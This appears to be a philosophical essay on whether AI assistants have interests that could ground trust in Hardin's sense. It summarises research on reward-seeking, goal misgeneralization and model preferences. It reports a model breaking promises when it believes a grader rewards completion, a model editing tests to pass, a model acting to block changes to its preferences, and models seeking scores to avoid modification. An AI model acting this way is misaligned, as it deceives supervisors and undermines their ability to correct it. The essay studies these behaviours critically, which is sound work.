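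An assistant can respond to a user's trust, at least superficially. A user who adds "I'm handing in my notice on Friday because of what you said" may well get a more careful reply, because that sentence is part of the model's input. Pope's claim that trust makes no difference to an AI's performance is therefore too simple for systems of this kind. Al's question about the guide dog then applies to the assistant almost unchanged. The assistant might be producing the kind of caution that raters rewarded when users mentioned resigning, or it might be responding to what this user needs. The difference would be easiest to see in situations that training didn't cover. A guide dog that has learned to stop at kerbs may or may not slow down when its owner begins to limp, and an assistant that has learned to be careful about resignations may or may not take into account that this user's partner is about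 to lose their job too.

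## Is the reward or training objective itself an interest of the system?

Engineers often say that a model tries to maximise its reward, much as a shopkeeper tries to maximise profit. This may be literally true, or it may only be a loose description of something engineers do to the model. If it is literally true, an assistant has an interest in every answer it gives, and the rest of Hardin's test is whether that interest encapsulates the user's. To choose between these readings, we need to look at where the reward enters the process.

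### What a reward does to a model

For any request *x*, a language model gives each possible reply *y* some probability. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, writes this as π(*y* | *x*) and multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces of text to get the probability of a whole reply. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, written together as θ. If *R*(*y*) is the reward for reply *y*, the model's average reward on the request is

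*J* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) *R*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Reinforcement learning changes θ so that *J* rises. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as one nudges each parameter. The rewards themselves do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient of *J*. Since ∇π equals π times ∇log π, the gradient is an average over the replies that the model produces, and training takes a step of some size α in that direction:

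Δθ = α · E[*R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*)].

For each reply, the policy-gradient rule computes the change in the parameters that would make that reply more likely, and weights that change by the reward. The methods companies use on language models refine this rule, but most keep its core.

Suppose that a model has only two replies to the user with the weak business plan. It can agree that the plan is good, or it can correct the user by pointing to the four months of savings and the missing customers. Each reply has an adjustable score. Both scores start at 0, and the model turns them into probabilities by the usual formula,

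*p*(agree) = e^*s*(agree) / (e^*s*(agree) + e^*s*(correct)),

so each reply starts with probability 0.5. The reward model gives 1 to agreeing and 0.4 to correcting. To make a reply more likely at this point, one raises its own score at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the other score at the same rate. With a step of size 1, the score for agreeing therefore changes by

0.5 × 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15,

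and the score for correcting falls by 0.15. The gap between them is now 0.3, and the probability of agreeing is 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.57. After ten such steps it is about 0.89.

In practice, training uses a sample of replies instead of the full average, and engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.7, agreeing scores +0.3 and correcting scores −0.3. Sampling a reply that agrees makes agreeing more likely, and sampling one that corrects makes correcting less likely. Either way, the probability of agreeing is again 0.57.

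None of this required the model to represent reward. It received a plan and a request, and produced a reply. A separate program then computed the 1 or the 0.4 and used it to adjust two scores. A program could adjust two cells in a spreadsheet the same way, and nobody would think the cells wanted a 1.

The size of the average step depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the company added 10 to both, so that agreeing earned 11 and correcting 10.4, the score for agreeing would still rise by 0.15. A shopkeeper who received an extra £10 a day whatever he did might run the shop exactly as before, but he would be £10 a day better off. On Feinberg's account, having an interest in something means standing to gain or lose by it, and it is hard to see the extra 10 points as a gain for the model because they change nothing in it.

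The pretraining objective is no better a candidate. During pretraining, the model predicts text that people have already written, so nothing it does can make that text easier to predict. If it still came to want low prediction error, it would have a reason to steer every later conversation towards something very predictable, such as one word repeated forever. Assistants do not generally do this. An assistant is also trained on several objectives in turn, so anyone who equates its interest with its objective must say which objective counts or accept that its interests change with each new training stage.

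### Selecting behaviour without becoming its aim

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that many researchers had confused what training selects for with what the trained system wants. He describes reward as a chisel that shapes an agent's thinking. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm towards it. Later the robot works out that the button has been changing it. Turner sees no reason why it should then seize the button, because the presses strengthened its handling of rubbish, not thoughts about the button. If it cares about a tidy room, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

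By the test in Turner's essay, an agent is a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An assistant that met this test would rather get a high score for a reply nobody would ever read than give the user sound advice nobody would score. We cannot tell from the arithmetic above which a given assistant would choose, since either preference could have produced the same scores in training.

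Turner thinks that even if training keeps whatever earns reward, it need not produce systems that aim at reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain spot, which is also the only red thing in the room. Training then favours an agent that seeks the spot, or red things, just as strongly as one that seeks reward. He also points to people, whose brains have their own reward system. Someone may know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still avoid it because it would ruin things they care about.

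### The goal trained for and the goal learned

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the objective used to train a model from any objective the trained model itself has. The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select a model. Some models may themselves search among possible actions for those that do best by a criterion of their own, called the mesa-objective. The two objectives can agree on every training case and then diverge on a new one. A model that only has a large stock of habits has no mesa-objective, though its habits can still fit the training cases and fail elsewhere.

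Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately set up such a divergence in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so an agent aiming for the coin would have earned the same reward as one aiming for the right-hand end. When the researchers tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still coped with the obstacles but often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

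A character that only runs to the right will often run into the coin, so getting the coin doesn't show that an agent was seeking it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 such levels and afterwards got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small lead may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' own agents also did somewhat better than an agent that ignored the coin would have.

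When the researchers moved the coin around in some of the training levels, the agents learned to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train an agent that found coins anywhere.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a system's interest is its reward function. Both agents received 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, yet one learned to run to the wall and the other learned to fetch coins. The difference between their aims must lie in something that training left in them, which the reward function alone does not determine.

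The CoinRun results do not rule out the possibility that both agents wanted reward and the first was mistaken about where to find it. But this explanation credits a small game-playing network with a belief about its own training that it did not need. Testing the explanation would require changing what a system believes about its reward and seeing whether its behavior changes to match. Researchers have since done this with language models.

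Evolution offers a similar case, because reproductive fitness helps to explain people's interests without being one of them. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but few people judge how their lives are going by counting descendants. They want food, sex, company and happy children, which went together with reproduction for most of human history, and they still want them now that contraception has weakened the link. A couple who choose not to have children and live contentedly into old age have not acted against their interests just because they leave no descendants.

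The comparison with evolution has limits. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that separates learning from acting, finds it unhelpful for understanding how agents come by their goals. Humans are born with few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives, so a child's upbringing may be a closer parallel to training. People can also come to care about fitness once they have heard of it. Some men, for example, donate sperm to have as many children as possible. An ancestor who knew nothing of heredity could not have had that aim in the same form, and the agent in CoinRun is in a similar position with regard to reward. Language models are in a different position, because their training text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and much speculation about machines that crave reward.

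### The case for taking reward as the goal

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton give reward a far larger role than Turner does. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from other squirrels, so one simple reward signal could account for perception, memory and some social skill. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that maximising reward leaves much of intelligence unexplained, including knowledge, language and imitation.

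Sutton has also held that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. This is a claim about how goals can be described, and it doesn't settle whether a model that has goals also wants the reward used to train it. An observer could accurately describe the agent that runs past the coin as maximising a signal that rewards reaching the wall, though the agent was trained on a different signal. So even if Sutton is right, the reward that a company used in training need not be the one that describes what the assistant now pursues.

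Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not build a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply, records a more direct objection by the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Some game-playing programs, for instance, learn to predict how much reward each possible move will bring and search for the move with the highest prediction, so reward, or at least an estimate of it, guides their choices. A language model has no such component by design, but it could learn to do something similar in its reasoning, since it already has the concept of reward. Turner accepted this point in a note he added to his essay in 2025. He wrote that in 2022 he had not understood how pretraining would allow a model to think about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that the question was an empirical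 one.

The experiments so far mostly concern o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined saved copies of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. As this stage went on, the model's written reasoning more often discussed how it might be graded, rewarded or monitored. In tests of its honesty and obedience, the share of samples in which it remarked that it was being tested in this way rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. In one sample it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation". *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they show.

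A model's written remarks about grades are weak evidence of what motivates it, since it might have acted the same way without them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's beliefs and observed its behavior. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these roles are reversed. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

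| Saved copy of o3 | Breaks its promise if it has learned that the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if it has learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, much more than the early copy's did. The researchers found a similar pattern in trivial choices of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the model became more likely during training to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

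This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to its reward, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, in copies that had not yet had safety training. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in ways the researchers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues think a model may seek reward in one setting and not another. They mention that a model could reason about graders in coding work while following simpler rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat. Advice on a business plan is closer to ordinary chat than to coding work.

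Similar signs appear in models other than o3. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and found traces of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In August 2026, the testing organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt), a report on a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they would be scored.

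Even a model that acts on its beliefs about a grader may not want reward for its own sake. It might seek high scores as a means to something else, for instance because scoring well helps it avoid being changed. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes tests in which the model's instructions ask for one kind of number and a nearby hint suggests that another kind will earn the reward. o3 followed the hint more often late in training than it had earlier, and sometimes did so even after reading that people would review its reasoning. Some observers had concluded that the model simply sought reward within each task. One of the researchers replied that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". This matters for Hardin's question because reward would be the model's interest only if the model wanted it for its own sake. If reward were a means, the interest would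 be whatever the model was using it to get.

### What the user would be to a model that wanted reward

If an assistant did want reward for its own sake, it would have the stake that Hardin's automaton lacked. Whether that would help the user depends on how the assistant's stake relates to the user's.

Such an assistant would care about the user only as the source of a score, or as a clue to what would score well. It would attend to the user's interests for the sake of the score, not because they were the user's. Given the business plan, it would look at the four months of savings because a grader might look for them. It would encourage the user if it believed that graders liked encouragement, and if it came to believe that they liked caution, it would warn the same user about the same plan, even though nothing in the user's life had changed. If the user's circumstances changed so that resigning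 became reckless, it would change its advice only if the grader was likely to notice.

Hardin does not require affection. Wanamaker could care about his customers only as a source of income and still treat them well, because he earned that income only if they came back. A model's reward, by contrast, normally arrives at the end of an answer or a task, long before anyone knows how the business has done, and often from a reward model that has no information about what happened to the user. In the terms of the repeated game, this is a single round. Even a thumbs-up from the user would come before the savings ran out.

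The coding experiments contain a small example of such a conflict. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They told one copy that graders preferred one way of writing a list in code and users preferred another, and told a second copy the opposite. Swapping the preferences changed how often the model used a given style by 29 percentage points, in the grader's favour. They repeated the experiment with a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks without checking how it passed the tests, so it learned to cheat by editing them. The change in that version was 83 points. List style matters very little to anyone, but the documents described what users wanted, and the version with the most practice at winning reward gave those wishes the least weight.

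A user could not easily tell from an assistant's advice whether it serves the grader or the user. As long as the grader rewards what is good for users, both kinds of assistant give the same answers. The one that serves the grader is reliable for as long as the grader rewards the right answers and the assistant believes the grader is present.

### A deployed model receives no reward

When somebody uses an assistant, there is usually no grader, and nothing computes a reward for the answer about the business plan. *Two notions of a goal* describes this in terms of two processes, learning and acting. People do both at the same time, so what happens to them today changes what they will aim at tomorrow, but an agent whose training has stopped only acts after deployment.

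This makes it hard to maintain that the assistant's interest is simply the reward itself. If it were, the assistant would have nothing at stake in any conversation with a user, because no reward depends on the conversation. It would have interests only in the laboratory, where it meets no users. Hardin's account needs the assistant to have a stake in its conversations with users, because he asks what the other party has at stake in dealing with me.

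Someone who identifies the reward with the model's interest could say that a desire can outlive any chance of satisfying it. A man may go on working to impress a father who has died. Likewise, a model might act for a score that will never come, perhaps because it takes the conversation for a test. This seems to happen occasionally. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns in ordinary use, and in about 0.01% of conversations in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding assistant. The model showed no awareness of its actual setting in any of the cases they confirmed. These figures include only reasoning the model wrote out, so the true rate may be higher. But in such a case, the model's interest could only be a tendency, left by training, to act as though someone were scoring, rather than the reward itself.

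In most conversations, the user's request, rather than reward, seems to direct the model. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat having goals and learning from feedback as separate capacities of an agent. They observe that people mostly set the goals of today's AI agents from outside and leave the agent to work out the steps, as a passenger gives a driverless car a destination. By this account, an assistant asked to assess a business plan takes its goal from the user's request, though reward helped make it the kind of system that takes up requests.

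If a provider trains on users' clicks, a thumbs-up on the business-plan answer may become part of a reward, perhaps months later. The version of the model that gave the answer does not receive that reward. It changes the parameters of a later version, and the provider may have withdrawn the earlier one by then. During training, too, each reward changes the parameters that produced the rewarded output. For the assistant in the conversation to have a stake in the future reward, it would have to care what its successor will be like. Højmark and colleagues do consider models that seek good scores to avoid being modified. Such a model would have an interest that reaches beyond the conversation, but that interest would be in keeping its present aims, whatever they are, and the reward would matter to it only because it could change them.

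## Do the dispositions a model learns amount to interests?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned to head for the right-hand wall, although its reward came only from coins. Such learned dispositions are stronger candidates for interests than the reward itself, because they remain after training ends and shape what an assistant tells every user. An assistant may have a settled tendency to point out weak spots in a plan or to find something kind to say about it. But many tendencies are not interests. For example, someone who always puts on the left shoe first usually has nothing at stake in the order.

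The friend with business experience shows what more an interest would involve. If she cares how things go for the user, she will care however the user words the question, and whether they talk over dinner or by email. She will weigh her concern against other things fairly consistently, perhaps missing a film to read the plan but not her sister's wedding. She will also accept some discomfort for the user's sake, such as an awkward evening after a frank conversation. Researchers can look for the same signs in a model: stability across wordings and contexts, consistent trade-offs, and readiness to accept a disadvantage.

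Anyone who thinks interests require feelings will want more than these signs. But a disposition that showed none of them could hardly be the kind of interest Hardin needs, because that interest must move B even when something else pushes B to act differently.

### Coherent choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent trade-offs in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

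They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale of value. On this scale, the value of an event *x* varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The model should then choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.0, a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time. If one set of means and variances predicts the choices well, the choices hang together.

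The larger models' preferences were mostly consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The larger models also valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible outcomes, which is the standard rule in decision theory. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their most valued option over 60% of the time.

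Some of the values were disturbing. Curves fitted to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues do not equate these values with the reward used in training. They suspect that the models' values resemble each other because companies pretrain them on much the same text.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had flipped. Larger models more strongly disliked futures that reversed their strongest preferences. These were responses to hypothetical questions, and the researchers do not claim that they show models resisting such changes. In December 2024, however, other researchers had reported that a model acted to stop training from changing its preferences.

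### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the finding about lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again valued them unequally. When they added a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair of countries.

Other small changes to the prompt also shifted models' answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. Listing the possible answers in reverse order, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often moved the responses by more than the typical difference between two countries' populations. In another test, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural outlook. Their ratings shifted when they had to give reasons first, and when they had to answer as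 a job applicant or a careers coach instead of a hiring manager.

GPT-4o may have had a preference about the lives despite its neutral answers. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and training a model to avoid offence would encourage the denial. Someone who says they don't mind where to eat, but picks the Italian restaurant whenever pressed, probably has a slight preference, though it would be odd to say they have an interest in Italian food. Similarly, a leaning that disappears when the model is allowed to decline to choose is unlikely to outweigh a temptation to let the user down.

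Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the agreement between a model's stated values and its choices depends on whether it is allowed to abstain. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using a list of 16 that included truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They then used 3,000 moral dilemmas to see which values each model favored when they conflicted. They compared each model's two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

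When the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had to choose every time, the correlation between its answers to abstract questions and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Depends" or "Equal preference" to the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues explain that abstaining filters out weak preferences. But when the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below, because they seldom chose an option. The researchers also put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions. This rarely brought its choices into line with the ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent.

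A fair standard for models has to allow for human inconsistency, because what people say they would pay for something also depends on how they are asked. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for human customers, makes this point and concludes that designers should ask whether a model is less consistent than the people it replaces. Most of the studies of models' values did not make that comparison. The results so far suggest that large models have some firm priorities and many others that largely result from the form of the question.

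### Choices the model has to carry out

Economists have long distrusted answers to hypothetical questions, because people don't have to live with the result. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 20 models from ten providers, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by making them carry out the options they chose. The paper uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and takes no position on whether the models feel anything.

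In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long, then completed the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. The models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative tasks required equally long answers. The difference was generally bigger in more capable models. Training a model to be a helpful assistant would not obviously produce this, since users have a lot of tedious work they want to hand over.

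In another experiment, each model saw pairs of questions and answered the one it preferred. Most of the questions came from Quora. Wang and colleagues wrote the rest to invite the kind of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like, mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred these invented questions.

The researchers also estimated how particular features of a question affected its chance of being picked, using the Elo scale used to rate chess players. An option rated *d* points higher than another has a 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of being picked over it. The table converts the average effects into the chance that a model would pick the question over an otherwise matching one at the baseline level, where 50% means no preference.

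| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance that a model picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| High risk that an answer would cause harm | −120 | 33% |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |

Our user with four months of savings is asking the sort of question that the models avoided. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy. They suggest that training on human ratings once made models flatter people openly and now makes them avoid unwelcome truths. But the experiment tested which question models chose to answer. In an ordinary conversation the assistant doesn't choose the question, and it may answer frankly one that it would have avoided if given a choice.

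The numbers also warrant caution because models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels. Some models also strongly favoured the option in one position on the page, whatever the two options were. In another experiment, with professional tasks, more capable models seemed to have more consistent preferences, but this link largely disappeared when the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position bias.

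In these experiments, the model gives up only the chance to do the other task. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested heavier consequences by having models play for points in a game where taking the most points would bring a penalty such as shutdown or deletion. A model that cared about being deleted should give up points once the threat becomes serious enough. For several combinations of model and threat, however, the choices either barely changed or changed erratically as the threat grew.

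*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Claude Opus 4 could enter any of four rooms that held letters on different themes, and it chose its favourite theme 42% of the time. It still chose that theme 36% of the time when the room cost ten times as much to enter as the room with its least favourite theme, and 33% of the time when the favourite room paid a tenth of the reward. A model that cared only about coins would almost never have gone there. But losing game coins is a sacrifice for the model only if it cares about them, and other models gave up their favourite theme more readily.

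Wang and colleagues mention a more direct test of motivation. In 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work from models by offering them outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. This counts against treating the preferences as interests in Hardin's sense. Wanamaker took care because he wanted his customers to come back, and a preference that makes no difference to how well a model works could not motivate care in that way.

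None of these experiments tests whether the model cares who benefits. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a method that could. It offers a model the same task in versions where a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does it for its own interest, or no one will read it. If a model more readily took on a tedious list when a user needed it, the user's need would be affecting its choice. This would still be evidence about users in general, whereas Hardin's definition, read strictly, requires regard for the particular user.

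### Who would have the interest?

Mazeika and colleagues built their scale of value from many separate exchanges. Each exchange started fresh and ended after one answer, so none contained enough choices to be coherent or incoherent. If the preferences belong to anything, they must belong to something the exchanges share.

If a model's preferences vary with the character it plays, it is misleading to credit them to its parameters (also called weights), much as it would be to credit a novelist with everything her characters want. The parameters are the obvious candidate for having interests because they last from one conversation to the next and every disposition of the model depends on them. But the same parameters can produce the lines of a cautious accountant and a reckless gambler when a user asks for a story about both. Wang and colleagues cite several recent studies in which a model's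 behaviour largely follows the persona it is imitating, and Khan and colleagues saw ratings change with the assigned role. Parameters also stay fixed during a conversation, so nothing the user does there can make them better or worse off.

Another candidate is the assistant character, the helpful adviser that training teaches the model to play by default. Users get to know this character, and it seems more natural to call the assistant frank than to say this of the billions of numbers that make up the model. It is less natural to say that a character can gain or lose. Sherlock Holmes wants to catch Moriarty, but nobody is really harmed if he fails. One could answer that the assistant is not merely fictional, since it gives real advice to real people. But the same character advises millions of users, so any interest it has would more plausibly lie in remaining a good adviser than in how one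 user's business turns out.

The third possibility is the single conversation, meaning the particular run of the model that is working on the user's plan. It comes closest to being the party that the user deals with, because it has the savings figure and the doubts the user expressed halfway through. But it usually ends when the user stops writing, so in the repeated game its weight on the future would be close to zero. Other conversations run on the same parameters at the same time, and nothing that goes wrong in this one affects them. Notes saved between conversations would link the runs in a chain, but each would still be a new run reading what earlier ones had saved.

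*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) quotes John Locke's description of a person as "the same thinking thing in different times and places". A human friend is one person who has the character, remembers the user's troubles and stands to lose the friendship, but in an assistant these features do not all belong to the same thing. The experiments give evidence about the parameters or the character, but the user deals with a conversation.

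Ward also suggests that we should be more willing to regard a system as an agent if it robustly pursues coherent goals in many environments. He observes that language models sometimes change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant details of the prompt. The assistant character meets this standard best, because training is meant to make it behave consistently everywhere. This consistency would make it more plausible that the character has a virtue, such as honesty, than that it has a stake in one person's life.

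### Trustworthy without an interest

Hardin's chapter on trustworthiness in *Trust and Trustworthiness* treats dispositions separately from interests and distinguishes bald dispositions from moral ones. Someone with a bald disposition simply tends to do what others count on them to do, while someone with a moral disposition does so from a commitment to what is right. On this classification, an honest model would have a disposition, perhaps a bald one, but no stake in the user, so it would not encapsulate the user's interests however stable its honesty was.

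In *Trustworthiness and Moral Character*, Simpson (2013) thinks that Hardin gives interest too large a role in explaining trustworthiness. He argues that people's rational pursuit of their own interests, in response to outside rewards and penalties, cannot explain many socially important forms of trustworthiness. He thinks that explaining these forms requires a richer psychology, and that moral character is a plausible explanation in some important cases.

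For example, a night carer may look after a dying man who has no family and will never be able to complain. If she is gentle with him when nobody is watching, a wish to continue the relationship explains very little of her gentleness. Advice is often similar, because the user may be unable to trace a failure back to it, and an honest adviser would mention the missing customers whether or not the user could.

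Hardin allows that such character exists, and Simpson claims only that it explains some cases. They disagree mostly about how common it is among people, which matters little for a model that a company has trained to be honest. Hardin also argues that character cannot explain how you can be right to trust someone I am right to distrust. That argument has less force here, because the same assistant answers both of us.

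We rarely see enough of a stranger to judge their character, and Hardin doubted that trust based on character or moral commitment could apply to many relationships on the internet. But researchers can test an assistant in thousands of situations in a week. This makes its character easier to study than a neighbour's, as long as signs that it is being tested don't change its behaviour.

The evidence would need to show that the model's honesty is robust. Situationist philosophers use psychological experiments to argue that small features of a situation explain more of people's conduct than traits such as honesty do. D'Cruz (2015) holds that genuine trust requires a belief that the other person is capable of robust dispositions. The experiments on wording raise the same worry about models. The late copy of o3 mostly kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded,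 so it did not have an honest character in this sense. A model that admitted bad news however the user asked, and whatever it believed about graders, would come closer to having one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a robust disposition is enough to make someone trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question which motive, if any, a trustworthy person must have. If no particular motive is necessary, a dependably honest model could be trustworthy, but if trustworthiness requires goodwill or moral commitment, a record of true answers would not be enough.

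Honesty also covers less than Hardin's definition. Suppose the user asks only for help wording a resignation letter, and not about the business plan. An honest assistant could improve the letter without saying anything false, but a friend who had seen the plan would bring up the savings before the user sent the letter. So even if a user can trust an honest assistant to answer truthfully, they might be wrong to expect it to look out for them.

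### A motive that training put there

In *Trust and Society*, Hardin says that we mostly don't choose our affections, yet he allows them to ground trust. A father does not decide to love his newborn daughter, and later she can trust him because he loves her. If the trusted person need not have chosen the affection, lack of choice alone does not disqualify a model's concern for users. Hardin's view makes it hard to object, as some people will, that even a robust concern could not count because a company put it there.

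A disposition can be instilled deliberately and still be real, so the fact that training is deliberate, while affection just happens, does not by itself show that a model lacks interests. Medical schools set out to instil a concern for patients, and a doctor's concern is no less real for that. Anomaly argues that market dealings typically promote trustworthiness, and counts this in favour of free trade. If a government opened its markets partly for this reason, its merchants' honesty would still be real.

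However, Hardin's remark does not show that training has produced any affection. Nobody doubted the father's love, only whether its origin mattered. With a model, we are unsure which dispositions training has produced. They might be a fondness for contemplative questions and a dislike of giving bad news rather than affection. This doubt may partly explain the appeal of the complaint about origins, but we can settle it better by looking at how the model behaves than by asking where its dispositions came from.

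Another objection is that a provider can retrain the motive at will. A medical school loses most of its influence over its students once they graduate, and no one can adjust a father's love in response to market competition. But a provider keeps its control for as long as it runs the model. It can replace a frank assistant with a more soothing one under the same name, and the user may not find out until the advice has gone wrong.

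A motive can be real now even if it could later be removed. If a pill could end a father's love for his daughter, he would not love her any less today. But if someone else held the pill and had their own reasons to use it, she would have to consider what that person might do before she could count on her father for the next ten years. The threat of retraining therefore matters little to a user who wants one opinion on a plan this afternoon, but much more to one who expects the assistant's guidance through the first years of a new business.

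A model that resisted retraining would seem to own its motives more fully. Ward emphasises that persons can reflect on their aims and bring themselves to change, and in early 2025 he knew of no tests of whether a language model could do this. A friend who realises she has been flattering the user can resolve to stop. If a model can't do this, somebody else has to correct it, and resisting retraining would preserve a habit of avoiding unwelcome truths as firmly as it preserved honesty. A user therefore has reason to want the provider to keep the power to retrain, even though the assistant will then stay frank only as long as the provider wants it to.

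## Who has the stake in the relationship, the model or its provider?

In Hardin's standard case, B treats A well because B wants their relationship to continue. This requires B to recognize A from one meeting to the next, expect further meetings, and stand to lose something if A ends the relationship.

A language model without added memory does none of this. If the user with the business plan comes back a week later and writes, "I've handed in my notice, as we discussed", the model has only that sentence to work from, because nothing in its parameters records the earlier conversation. It can offer to look at the revised forecast next week, but whether that conversation happens doesn't affect how it computes today's answer. If the user cancels and moves to a rival, the company loses a subscription, but the model goes on answering other people exactly as before.

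In the repeated game, this sets *w*, the weight on the future, to zero, so B does better by betraying, as in a single round. Raising *w* to 0.05 hardly helps, since B then earns about 3.2 points in total by cooperating and about 5.1 by betraying. With *w* at zero, B will betray whenever betrayal yields more than 3 points.

That result holds for a player who wants the points, and a model probably doesn't. Some experimenters have used an AI system as the trustee in the trust game. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that such systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A model that sends back £200 of the £400 has not given up £200 in the way a person would. So we can't predict from the arithmetic that an assistant will let the user down. The arithmetic does rule out one explanation of an assistant's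 frankness, that it hopes to keep the user. The frankness has to come from dispositions left by training or from the company's instructions.

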